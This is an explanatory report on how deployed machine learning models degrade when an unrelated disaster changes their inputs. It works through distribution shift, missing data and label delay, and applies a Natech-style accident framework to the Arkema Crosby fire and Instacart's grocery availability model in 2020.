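# How deployed machine learning systems behave when an unrelated disaster changes their inputs

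## What a disaster changes in a model's inputs

A machine learning model is a program that engineers fit to past examples to predict an outcome from a set of inputs. A bank's model uses a borrower's income and payment history to estimate the chance of default. A hospital's model uses pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate the chance that a patient is about to get worse. A model is deployed once an organisation puts it to everyday use. People who act on its output assume that new data will resemble the examples it was fitted to, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

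Disasters break that assumption. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the United Nations glossary, defines a disaster as a serious disruption of the way a community or society works, with human, material, economic or environmental losses. A disaster is unrelated to a model if the builders did not design the model to handle it, and if it changes the world the model's inputs describe without damaging the model itself. For example, a pandemic changes the borrowers a credit model scores but not the model's code.

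Models built to forecast disasters or their effects are a different case, because their builders planned for events such as storms and fires. Huynh and Kiang (2023), in *AI for Anticipatory Action*, survey models that estimate how many homes a cyclone will damage or how many people wildfire smoke will send to hospital. Changing data causes problems for these models too, and they have few examples to learn from because disasters are rare.

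Deliberate attacks are also a separate field, with their own guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy lists evasion (crafting inputs to fool a finished model) and poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) among the attacks on predictive models. Unlike an attacker, who looks for inputs on which a model fails, a flood changes inputs independently of the model, so the errors can occur anywhere.

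Disasters can also damage the machines that run the models. The research firm First Street found that 79% of the world's data centre capacity is at elevated risk from hazards such as flooding, extreme wind and wildfire, according to *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (The News International, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of the year's major outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling. A server failure is easier to notice than a change in inputs after an unrelated disaster, because the failure stops the model's outputs, while a model with changed inputs keeps producing them in the usual format and at the usual speed.

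### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe the data a model meets by a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs x and outcome y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and the one in use. That joint distribution combines P(x) and P(y|x). P(x) describes which kinds of input appear, such as types of customer, patient or street, and how often. P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given a particular input, which a predictive model estimates.

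In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures of sunny days. Snow changes the pictures, but not what counts as a car. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input implies a different outcome. For example, a surge of spending on power tools and gardening supplies used to set off alerts at Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to financial companies. Such spending became ordinary during the pandemic in 2020, and the company had to revamp its models, according to the newsletter article *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*.

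Work on data streams often calls these two changes virtual drift and real drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds that they differ in practice because detecting a change in P(y|x) typically takes labelled data, meaning examples with the true outcome attached. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no model can withstand every possible concept shift, because the change comes from outside the learning procedure and the new relation between inputs and outcomes could be anything.

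The distinction between a change in P(x) and a change in P(y|x) is less clear in a disaster, because the real change is often in something nobody recorded. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to severe cases, in data that does not record severity. If severe cases become more common, treated patients recover less often, so P(y|x) changes even though the drug works exactly as before. The apparent concept shift comes from a change in the distribution of a hidden variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such hidden factors make changes in P(y|x) common in tabular data, whereas in image recognition the usual problem is a change in P(x).

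Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the ordinary measure of concept shift is undefined when new inputs lie outside the training data, because the old data contain no P(y|x) at those points to compare with. They instead pair new inputs with nearby old ones, using optimal transport (a way of matching two sets of points at the least total distance), and compare outcomes within the pairs. This gives a usable number, but it assumes that nearby inputs are a fair comparison, which is less plausible the more the new inputs differ from the old ones.

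### Changed records, blanks and late outcomes

A disaster also changes how organisations record data. During the pandemic, hospitals began to use new codes from ICD-10, the standard system for coding diagnoses. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on earlier codes performed worse from 2020 onwards because the frequency of the codes and the relations among them had changed.

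A model's inputs can change in the same way whether people behave differently or their behavior is recorded incorrectly. Leest and colleagues demonstrate this using data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. They simulated a drop in listening and, separately, a database fault that wrote zeros into the activity records of a random half of users. Recorded activity falls in both cases, but only an actual drop in listening raises the rate at which people leave.

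They then tested two standard ways to estimate the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, without new outcomes. Reweighting old examples to match the new mix missed the true score by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 under the database fault. A method that assumes only the records have changed, not the outcomes, missed by 0.41 and 0.05 respectively. When both happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error (0.06) than either method (0.11 and 0.36). These were simulated faults in one dataset, but a disaster is the kind of event that can change behaviour and record-keeping at the same time.

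Inputs can also go missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional US healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Presumably, many people had been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise sharply at once with no change in anybody's health.

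Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift. The underlying P(x, y) stays constant, but the pattern of missing values changes. In their simplest example, two inputs carry the same signal. In training, the first is nearly always missing and the second nearly always present, so the best linear model puts all its weight on the second. If the pattern reverses in deployment, the model does no better than always guessing the average outcome. With correlated inputs, it can do arbitrarily worse than that guess.

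The damage depends partly on whether the system records a missing value as missing or as zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the system marks missing values, the problem reduces to covariate shift, provided that values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always present. Hospital data often fails this condition, because doctors order blood tests based on what they suspect. A model can gain accuracy by using the pattern of missing values to make predictions, but *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that the gain can vanish when the reasons for the missing values change.

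The last change concerns outcomes. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome becomes known. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures it from the arrival of a case and notes that the usual way of testing models on data streams assumes no delay. In practice, a lender waits months to learn of a default, and a fraud team waits for an investigation or a customer's complaint. Some outcomes never become known, as in the loan approval example in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), where the lender learns only whether accepted applicants repay. A lender that approves fewer applicants in a crisis therefore learns less about its mistakes.

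In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for outcomes a blind period and tests what an organisation can still detect during it. The test added artificial shifts to a public set of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Warning signals that needed no outcomes always detected covariate shift, whether alone or mixed with concept shift. They missed concept shift that left the inputs unchanged, because the inputs contained no sign of it. Few disasters leave the inputs unchanged, so these signals will probably detect a shift, but they will not show whether the predictions are still good.

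An alarm that checks predictions against outcomes has to wait for the outcomes. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps. When they arrived a month late, it never sounded, but a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, which left little time for it to sound.

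### Two groups, similar totals

An example shows why the cause of a shift matters. If a model errs on 2% of cases in group A and 20% in group B, and 90% of cases belong to A, its total error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A disaster could change the mix of groups, the error rate within group A, or both.

| Situation | Share of A / B | Error in A | Error in B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
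| Before the disaster | 90 / 10 | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Only the mix changes | 30 / 70 | 2% | 20% | 14.6% |
| Only group A's error changes | 90 / 10 | 15% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Both change | 30 / 70 | 15% | 20% | 18.5% |

A change of mix alone brings the total to 14.6%, even though the model does as well on each group as before. A change within group A alone brings it to 15.5%. If the kinds of case in group A have not changed, that rise comes from concept shift. Someone watching only the total would have trouble telling the two changes apart.

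The two changes need different repairs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) suggests reweighting the old training data when familiar but difficult cases have become more common, and collecting new examples when the cases themselves are new. For the change of mix, then, engineers could refit the model with more weight on group B. That helps only if a better model of B is possible. If B is simply hard to predict, it may be more sensible to send those cases to people. Reweighting doesn't help with the change in group A, because the old examples of A show a relationship between inputs and outcomes that no longer holds. The paper recommends gathering fresh outcomes or finding new inputs in that situation, but fresh outcomes may take months to arrive because of label delay.

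When the mix and the relation both change, the share of the damage attributed to each depends on the convention used. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard split that changes the mix first and the relation second. Of the 14.7-point rise in the last row of the table, this split assigns 10.8 points to the mix and 3.9 to the relation. Reversing the order assigns 11.7 points to the relation. Cai and colleagues compare the old and new relation on a blend of the two mixes, and their formula assigns it about 9.4 points. All three calculations are correct, so anyone who claims that a disaster's damage to a model was "mostly" concept shift needs to say which method they used.

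The average also conceals Singh and colleagues' main concern, that performance seldom decays evenly across groups. When group A's error changes and group B's does not, people in group A face more than seven times as many mistakes.

### Why sudden shift is harder than slow drift

Every deployed model encounters some drift as tastes change and towns grow, and engineers periodically refit their models on newer data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes this gradual change from sudden drift, in which a new pattern replaces the old one at a precise moment, and gives COVID-19's effect on consumers as an example of sudden drift. Data can change quickly even when a disaster may unfold slowly for society. The UN glossary classifies epidemics as slow-onset disasters, but pandemic goods filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries in under a week, as the Benton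 Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* recounts, and retail models soon struggled.

Slow drift gives engineers a few examples of the new pattern each month, but a sudden shift leaves them with almost none. One week after the shift, a model refitted on the past 52 weeks has learned from 51 weeks of outdated data. A shorter span would drop the old data but leave very little to learn from. Preparing in advance is also hard. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which used more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital, reports that nobody could have foreseen at the start of the pandemic how far the data would move, and that its adjustments were therefore possible only in retrospect.

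The errors also come all at once. If the two-group model handles 10,000 cases a day, it makes 380 mistakes daily before the disaster and 1,460 after the mix of cases changes. A review team sized for 380 mistakes will fall behind on the first day, and the same event may well have sent half the team home. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to fail independently.

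YouTube had a similar experience in 2020. The company normally has people review the videos that its software flags, and it uses their decisions to train the software. With reviewers at home, YouTube let the software remove more videos on its own, and removals more than doubled in the second quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Part of the increase in successful appeals came from YouTube's deliberate choice to remove too much rather than too little, which would have had this effect even if the software had worked as well as ever.

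Unlike YouTube, Instagram lost a way to count its errors when the pandemic severely limited its appeals process. Users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second, when Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts, according to the digital rights group EFF. The drop in appeals is therefore not evidence that Instagram made fewer errors.

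More errors do not necessarily mean more harm, because a reviewer may catch the mistake, or a store shelf might have been empty whatever the model forecast. A failure multiplier is a system whose errors during a disaster add harm beyond what the disaster would have caused alone. Showing that a model was one requires tracing a wrong output to a decision, and that decision to a loss that people would otherwise have escaped. A drop in accuracy is not enough. This is hard to show because nobody can observe the same disaster both with and without the model. The evidence has to be judged separately for grocery, electricity, credit and hospital models in the pandemic, and for robotaxis in a blackout.

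## How industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards are studied

Safety engineers already have a method for tracing harm from a disaster, through a technical system, to the people it hurts. They developed it for natural-hazard triggered technological (Natech) accidents, which usually release hazardous material. Examples include an earthquake that cracks a fuel tank and a flood that cuts the power to a chemical store.

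Chemical releases after a 1999 earthquake in Turkey and the European floods of 2002 prompted the European Commission and a research institute in Kyoto to study how to prevent such accidents, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In Europe, operators of the most hazardous sites have had to cover natural hazards in their safety reports since a 2012 change in the law, according to *Natech Risk Management* (2020) from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

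### How common Natech accidents are

Natural events triggered about 2 to 5% of the hazardous releases recorded in selected chemical accident databases, according to a 2008 analysis cited in *Industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards* (Krausmann, Cozzani and colleagues, 2011). That average is a poor estimate of the risk at any one plant, because natural hazards concentrate accidents in certain places and weeks. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the US reporting centre logged 102 industrial releases caused in some way by the storm, of which 44 were controlled releases as plants shut down or restarted.

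*A comprehensive analysis of the occurrence of Natech events* (Ricci, Casson Moreno and Cozzani, 2021) estimates that a major hurricane strikes the southern US coast about twice in 100 years. Safety standards usually require that a plant have a severe accident less than once in 100,000 years. If only one major hurricane in a hundred caused a severe accident at a plant, hurricanes alone would cause such accidents 20 times as often as the standards allow.

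Krausmann and colleagues write the risk to a piece of equipment as a product. In its simplest form it is:

P(release) = F × H

The chance that a natural hazard causes a leak is estimated by multiplying H, the probability that the hazard reaches a given intensity during the equipment's service life, by F, the probability that the equipment fails and leaks at that intensity. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring each year, or 26% over 30 years. If a tank has a 20% chance of failing and leaking in such a flood, the chance of a leak over those 30 years is 0.26 × 0.20, or about 5%.

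Flood maps and rainfall records give a rough value for H. Estimating F requires detailed accounts of past accidents, including the water depth and how the tank failed. Necci and Krausmann (2022) point out in *Introduction to eNATECH* that general accident databases often lack these details.

### Why a natural hazard makes an accident worse

In an ordinary plant accident, one unit usually fails while the rest of the site, the power supply and the fire brigade remain available. A natural hazard can take all of these away. The Joint Research Centre warns that several tanks may leak at once over a wide area, and that the site may lose the electricity needed to shut down safely and the water needed to fight fires. A wall around a tank normally catches a leak, but oil escapes over the top once floodwater fills the space inside. Firefighters may be busy elsewhere or unable to reach the site, and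 people may be unable to shelter in damaged buildings.

Safeguards that work well on ordinary days can fail together when a single event disables them all, which is called a common-cause failure. In a domino effect, by contrast, one failure causes the next. The Joint Research Centre's *Methodology and Scenarios*, a study of fuel and explosives stores at a fictitious military base, models both direct damage from an earthquake or tsunami and the spread of an accident from one store to another.

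The difference matters for prevention. A fire wall between two tanks can stop a domino effect, but it cannot stop an earthquake from cracking both. A second backup generator adds little protection against floods if it stands as low as the first.

### Selecting accidents and reconstructing them

Researchers first decide which accidents to include. Ricci and colleagues searched six accident databases for words such as "flood" and "lightning", and went through more than 35,000 records. They kept records of accidents, incidents and losses of containment that were triggered by natural events in the industrial sectors they were studying. They excluded nuclear plants, farms and mines, where safety standards and types of accident differ. To avoid counting an accident twice, they compared dates, places, equipment and substances across the databases. This left about 9,100 events from 70 years, 86%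 of them triggered by weather such as storms, lightning and extreme temperatures.

The Joint Research Centre runs eNATECH, a free online database, to help explain how accidents unfolded, which a count of this kind cannot do. The database has operated since 2012. Necci and Krausmann describe its four types of record: the natural hazard, the industrial site, the accident, and attachments such as reports and articles. Several accidents can share one hazard record, so a researcher can see all the recorded accidents that a single storm triggered. A hazard record can also link to the hazard that caused it, as when an earthquake causes a tsunami.

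The accident record breaks each accident into one or more event sequences. A sequence has the shape of a bow tie: the causes lead in from one side to a loss of containment in the middle, and the consequences spread out on the other side. The database divides the events into three kinds:

- **Initiating events** are the damage that leads to a release, such as a flood lifting a tank off its base.
- **Critical events** are the loss of containment itself, such as oil leaking from that tank.
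- **Major events** follow the release, such as the oil catching fire or spreading down a river.

Each sequence belongs to one unit, such as a tank, so two tanks that fail in the same flood get separate sequences. If a fire at one tank later ignites the other, the first tank's whole sequence can appear as an event in the second tank's. Ordinary accident databases cannot show several accidents happening in parallel.

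Contributing factors, which are conditions that helped an event happen without being part of it, have their own entries. Examples are corrosion, an operator's error or a missing alarm. For some safeguards, the person entering the data also chooses a status: non-existent, unavailable, inadequate, inappropriate or unclear. For example, a backup generator under water was unavailable, while one that ran but supplied too little power was inadequate. The record then covers the substances, the weather, the emergency response, the consequences, the clean-up and the lessons. Database administrators check each record before publishing it, and contributors can keep a site's identity confidential.

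### The Arkema fire at Crosby

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, makes organic peroxides for plastics manufacturers. Organic peroxides constantly decompose and give off heat. Above a certain temperature, they produce heat faster than it can escape, which speeds up the decomposition and may set the product on fire. For the 11 refrigerated products at Crosby, that temperature ranged from 23 to 113 °F (−5 to 45 °C). Arkema kept them in seven cold warehouses at 0 °F (−18 °C) or below.

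The plant had several backups. Each warehouse had a spare refrigeration system, and diesel generators could replace mains power. Liquid nitrogen from a tank could cool the warehouses without electricity. As a last resort, workers could move the peroxides into refrigerated truck trailers, which could run for more than a week on a full tank of fuel.

Arkema had assessed these backups in a 2013 hazard analysis. The team rated a loss of power as a frequent event with serious consequences, which made the risk intolerable before safeguards. It then lowered the risk by two levels for the generators, one for the nitrogen and one for the ability to move the peroxides. Those four levels made the risk tolerable, so the team recommended nothing more. Subtracting levels this way is valid only if the backups fail independently of each other and of whatever cut the power. The team's report did not mention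 flooding.

Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on Friday, 25 August 2017. Arkema stopped production, topped up the diesel and nitrogen, and left a crew of 12 on site. The staff expected that even 40 inches of rain would bring only one or two feet of floodwater. The plant's gauge recorded a little over 39 inches, but the water rose to more than five feet in places.

On Sunday the crew switched off the warehouses one by one before the water reached the electrical equipment, and moved the peroxides to trailers on higher ground. After emptying three warehouses, they reported that they were unlikely to lose another. By night they had switched off six of the seven. They had also shut down a generator because of the water, and a supervisor had added a foot of pipe to the nitrogen connections to keep them above the flood.

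The main transformers failed at about 2 a.m. on Monday. Two generators started automatically, but the flood stopped one, and the crew switched off the other at about 5 a.m. before the water reached its electrical parts. Later that morning they found the nitrogen pipe and its extension under water. Then the forklifts and trucks broke down. The crew carried about 2,160 containers by hand from the last warehouse to a trailer, finishing by flashlight around midnight. Three loaded trailers were stuck in the floodwater, where their cooling probably failed.

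Responders evacuated the crew by boat on Tuesday and cleared about 205 residents from the surrounding area. Officials needed an evacuation radius of one mile but chose 1.5 miles, partly because responders were scarce. The larger zone was safer and, because of the layout of the roads, took fewer people to guard.

They also kept Highway 90 open through the zone, because the flood had closed the main alternative and rescuers needed a route east. Temperature readings from the trailers were supposed to warn them of a fire, but three of the nine trailers could not send readings. Just before midnight on Wednesday, two police officers drove through a white cloud near the plant. Officials closed the road, found no fire or temperature spike, concluded that the cloud was fog, and reopened the road. The cloud had probably come from a trailer that was sending no readings and that caught fire at about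 2 a.m. In all, 21 people sought medical attention. Two more trailers burned on Friday, and responders deliberately burned the other six on Sunday.

The CSB concluded that the flood was a common mode of failure for every layer of protection. Under industry guidance, a safeguard counts in this type of analysis only if it is effective, can be checked, and is independent of both the initiating event and the other safeguards. Arkema's rules also excluded any safeguard that the initiating event could disable. None of the backups met these requirements in a flood as deep as Harvey's.

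A better analysis may not have prevented the fire. The water rose more than two feet above the level of a 500-year flood. When the CSB repeated Arkema's analysis for such a flood without counting any backup as protection, the risk fell in the middle category, "evaluate options", because the event was so rare. A US engineering standard would have required new equipment at the site to stand above an elevation of 54 feet, but the water in a nearby ditch reached about 54.5 feet. The CSB judged that the existing safeguards could probably have coped with a 100-year flood.

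The crew parked six of the trailers on high ground, at 52 feet. A trailer's fuel tank sits about 3.4 feet above the ground, so the tanks there, at 55.4 feet, would have stayed nearly a foot above the water. The CSB thought all the trailers would likely have kept their cooling on that ground if workers could have stayed to look after them. To use this backup, Arkema needed to load and move the trailers before the water stopped the trucks.

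The company also had a warning from its insurer, which reported in September 2016 that the site lay in a floodplain and estimated the losses from a 500-year flood, though it recommended no action on flooding. The manager who met the insurer's engineers retired in early 2017, and his interim replacement did not know about the report.

### Near misses and missing reports

In October 2015 a storm flooded the Crosby site without reaching the warehouses or generators. The flood could have served as a warning, but a database that lists only releases would omit it because nothing leaked. Long-serving employees remembered Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 as the plant's worst flood, but the highest two-day rainfall nearby was 2.7 inches during Allison, compared with 13 inches during the 2015 storm and 23 inches during a 1994 hurricane.

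*The Importance of Near Miss Reporting to Further Improve Safety Performance* defines a near miss as any event that could have escalated into an accident. When the paper appeared, companies did not yet generally accept near-miss reporting as part of safety management. eNATECH accepts reports of near misses as well as accidents, but it relies on people to submit them.

Leaving near misses out of accident records makes safeguards look less reliable than they are. Suppose floods reach 20 plants, and the backups hold at 15 and fail at 5. A list of accidents contains only the five failures, so backups appear to fail every time. With the near misses included, they work in 75% of cases. Including near misses can also mislead, because a campaign to report more of them raises the number of recorded events even if plants have become no more dangerous.

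Accident databases also omit accidents. *An Analysis of the Database Coverage of Industrial Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials* compared seven databases covering 1984 to 1992 and found 535 separate accidents, 70% of which appeared in only one source. The study estimated the true number partly with a method similar to one biologists use to count animals. In the simplest version, if one list has 100 accidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both, then the second list includes a fifth of the accidents on the first. If it also includes a fifth of all accidents, there were 400 in total. The estimate is too low if both lists tend to include the same large accidents and miss the same small ones.

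Coverage also varies by country and source. The databases that Ricci and colleagues used include a French one that draws 87% of its records from France and a US one that relies on witnesses calling in spills, whose accounts are not always accurate. The team found that Natech events have become more frequent, but better reporting could explain part of the rise. Nobody systematically tracks how many industrial sites are in hazard zones, so researchers cannot easily convert accident counts into rates.

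The Joint Research Centre's *eNATECH Database* (2026) gives eNATECH's main purpose as searching and analysing accidents to learn lessons. These gaps matter less for that purpose, because a well-documented case can show how a safeguard failed even if nobody knows how often that happens. Similarly, a handful of documented cases can show how machine learning models fail in disasters, but not what share of deployed models fail, because models that keep working attract little attention.

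### A case record for machine learning models

The eNATECH fields need some changes to suit a machine learning model. A flood can damage a plant's equipment, but an unrelated disaster changes the model's input data while leaving the model itself intact. The record therefore needs an entry for the changed inputs, separate from the model's response to them. A record with six parts covers everything from the disaster to the repair.

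| Part | Question about the model | Closest eNATECH entry | Crosby in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What happened, where and when? | Natural hazard | Hurricane Harvey |
| Changed inputs | How did the data differ from the training data? | Conditions at the site | Over five feet of water, where staff expected one or two |
| Model response | What did the model predict, and how wrong was it? | Initiating and critical events | Cooling failed and peroxides decomposed |
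| Safeguards | Which checks worked, and which did not? | Contributing factors, emergency response | Generators, nitrogen and three trailers lost to the flood |
| Consequences | Who acted on the output, and who was harmed? | Major events, consequences | Nine trailers burned, 21 people sought medical attention |
| Recovery | What did people change, and how long did it take? | Remedial activities, lessons | Controlled burn, then new studies of site elevation and flooding |

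Asking all six questions of every case reveals gaps in the record. For example, a company may publish the size of its forecast errors but not who relied on the forecasts. The entry for consequences then has to be "unknown", an option that eNATECH also offers for types of event.

The status labels for safeguards also apply to deployed machine learning systems. A reviewer sent home because of the pandemic is "unavailable", and one who is at work but has four times the usual number of cases is "inadequate". The first calls for a substitute, and the second for fewer cases or more staff.

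Separating the model's response from its safeguards also prevents the common mistake of treating a change in safeguards as a loss of accuracy. The rise in YouTube's removals in 2020 was partly deliberate, so it belongs under safeguards unless separate evidence shows that the software had become less accurate.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The strongest similarity is that one event can both cause the problem and disable the safeguards against it. Hurricane Harvey cut the power at Crosby and also disabled the backups. A pandemic can change a model's inputs, keep its reviewers at home and delay the outcomes that would reveal its errors. In both situations, listing safeguards is not enough, and someone has to check whether the same event would disable each one. The Joint Research Centre advises operators to treat any measure that would not work during a natural hazard as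 ineffective in their emergency plans, a rule that would suit a model's human reviewers equally well.

The people who understand the hazard also tend to be outside the team that needs their knowledge. At Crosby, flooding was a civil engineering problem until it stopped the cooling and created a chemical hazard. Similarly, the people who maintain a credit model are unlikely to be experts on epidemics.

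The comparison with industrial accidents fails on how harm occurs, because a bad prediction causes harm only when a person or system acts on it, while warm peroxides burn whatever anyone decides. If a model overestimates a borrower's risk of default, the borrower is harmed only once a lender refuses the loan or charges more for it, so people have an extra chance to prevent the harm. That chance is much smaller when software acts on its own output, as a robotaxi does.

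Models are also far easier to change than plants. Arkema could not raise its warehouses during a storm, and arranging licensed drivers to move the peroxides could have taken days or weeks. Engineers can switch off a model, limit its output or restore an earlier version within hours. However, the earlier version also learned from pre-disaster data, and label delay can hold up a proper refit.

A quick repair depends on noticing the problem, and problems are harder to notice in a model. The crew at Crosby could see the water rising towards the electrical equipment. Structural engineers can also compare a flood with the design, because they work with limit states, the hazard intensities that a structure can withstand without damage. Predictive models seldom come with a stated limit like this.

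## Grocery availability predictions in March 2020

Instacart, a North American grocery delivery company, keeps no stock of its own. Customers order through its app, and contract workers called shoppers collect the goods from supermarkets. Supermarkets typically sent Instacart a stock update once a day, but an item can sell out within hours. Instacart therefore built a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given store, as it explained in a post reproduced in Best Practice AI's *Instacart predicts availability of 200 million grocery items every 30 minutes*.

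Each item a customer orders becomes a training example, which the shopper labels by scanning the item or marking it "not found". The app uses the predictions to hide items that are probably missing, to suggest that customers choose a replacement, and to send shoppers to better-stocked stores.

### Trigger and changed inputs

In mid-February 2020, demand for toilet paper, canned vegetables and powdered milk jumped at warehouse stores such as Costco, and demand rose a week later at ordinary supermarkets, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Instacart’s Frantic Dash From Grocery App to Essential Service*. In March, Instacart's order volume grew by about 20% a day. The average basket grew by more than 35% in a month, and stores began to limit how much of some items each customer could buy, according to Mark Schaaf, the company's chief technology officer, in Instacart's *Building an Essential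 Service During a Pandemic*.

*Stocking up and stocking out* (McLaughlin, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median stock-out rate for packaged food rose by about 130% after 15 March, based on scanner data from 4,704 US grocery stores. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk writes in *Grocery store stock-out rates* that the rates were still fairly low.

For Instacart's model, this was mainly a concept shift. Flour in the same store, with the same record of being found, was now less likely to be in stock. The mix of orders also moved towards goods that were running out, which is a covariate shift.

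The labels may have changed as well. "Not found" covers both an empty shelf and an item the shopper couldn't find, for example because the store had moved it to a promotional display. Instacart's workforce grew from 180,000 shoppers to 500,000 in eight weeks, and one experienced shopper told Bloomberg Businessweek that newcomers were wandering aimlessly through the stores. Some of the extra "not found" labels probably came from new shoppers' inexperience, but Instacart has not published a breakdown.

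### What fell from 93% to 61%

A metric that Instacart used to evaluate its model for predicting grocery availability fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, then recovered to about 85% by 9 June, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). The article calls this metric accuracy, but the figures closely match what Bloomberg Businessweek calls the found rate, which is the share of ordered items that shoppers find on the shelf. The found rate was usually above 90% and dropped to 60% in late March. The 61% is therefore almost certainly not the share of the model's predictions that were correct.

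A good model can have a low found rate. Suppose a model gives each of 100 items a 60% chance of being found, customers order them all, and shoppers find 60. The found rate is 60%, but the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often items are found. A model that gives every item a 95% chance looks just as well calibrated when shelves are full and shoppers find about 95% of items, even if it has learned nothing about individual items.

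The found rate also leaves out every item the app hid. If the model wrongly predicts that a store has no eggs, customers can't order them there, so the rate doesn't count the mistake. The rate doesn't measure whether customers got an acceptable replacement or how long delivery took.

Some evidence suggests that the model itself became less accurate. Instacart wrote in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* (2023) that the model had trouble keeping up and that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened. The post does not give the size of the gap, and it cannot be calculated by comparing the found rate with the scanner data. The share of ordered items that shoppers failed to find rose more than fivefold, from 7% to 39%, while the stock-out rate that McLaughlin and colleagues measured a little more than doubled. But the scanner study covers food over a longer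 period, while Instacart's figure is for the worst weeks, includes goods such as toilet paper, and gives most weight to the items customers ordered most.

### Safeguards and consequences

Instacart learned about its errors quickly because shoppers normally report a missing item on the day of delivery. Engineers saw from the falling metric that they needed to retrain. Labels took longer to arrive for some orders because Instacart began offering delivery slots up to 13 days ahead. Items hidden by the app produced no new labels from orders, which made it harder to notice when they were back in stock.

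The replacement prompt was a weaker safeguard than it looked. The app suggests choosing a replacement when an item's score is low. If the score is too high, the app offers an item that isn't there and also omits the prompt. A single wrong score therefore defeats both protections, a weakness similar to that of the backups at Crosby, which Arkema had counted as independent. The suggested replacements could also be poor. The app repeatedly offered printer paper to customers looking for Cottonelle toilet paper.

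Customer support was inadequate at first. Instacart expanded its help desk from 1,200 people to more than 18,000, but one shopper still waited 12 hours for an answer, which came too late to complete the job.

The effects on customers are not well documented, but Instacart reports that the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock spiked at the start of the pandemic. If each item's availability were independent of the others, a customer ordering ten items would get all ten 48% of the time at a found rate of 93%, and less than 1% of the time at 61%. Real shortages cluster in certain goods and stores, so complete orders were probably more common than that.

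Customer complaints are weak evidence of how much the availability model contributed to these problems. *'We were 7,000th in line'*, by the Florida television station WFTV, reports complaints from seven customers, some about missing items. The two it describes in detail said that shoppers never handed over their orders. One was left without food and afraid to go out, but a better availability model would not have helped her.

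If an item was out of stock, wrongly predicting that it was available could deprive a customer of the chance to choose another item or store, at a time when the next delivery might be two weeks away. No published figures show how many customers lost that chance or how many had no other way to get food.

### Repairs and recovery

Instacart's engineers shortened the model's retraining window, the span of recent data on which they refit it, and ran the model more often. They also tuned its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as limits on the model's complexity.

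Published accounts disagree on how much data Instacart used and how often it ran its predictions. Vanian reports that the company went from using several weeks of data to at most ten days, and from running every three hours to every hour. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems*, based on an interview with Schaaf, reports that it went from 30 days of data to one week, sometimes three days, and from running every two hours to every hour. The company may have changed the settings more than once that spring.

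Running the model more often gives it fresher inputs but does not change the learned relationship between inputs and outcomes. If a shopper reports at 9:10 that the flour is gone, an hourly run can lower the flour's score by about 10:00, while a run every three hours might leave it unchanged until noon.

Instacart also changed the app to filter out-of-stock items from search results and put "out of stock" badges on items likely to be missing. It built a tool for retailers to send in their purchase limits, so that customers couldn't order more than a store would sell them.

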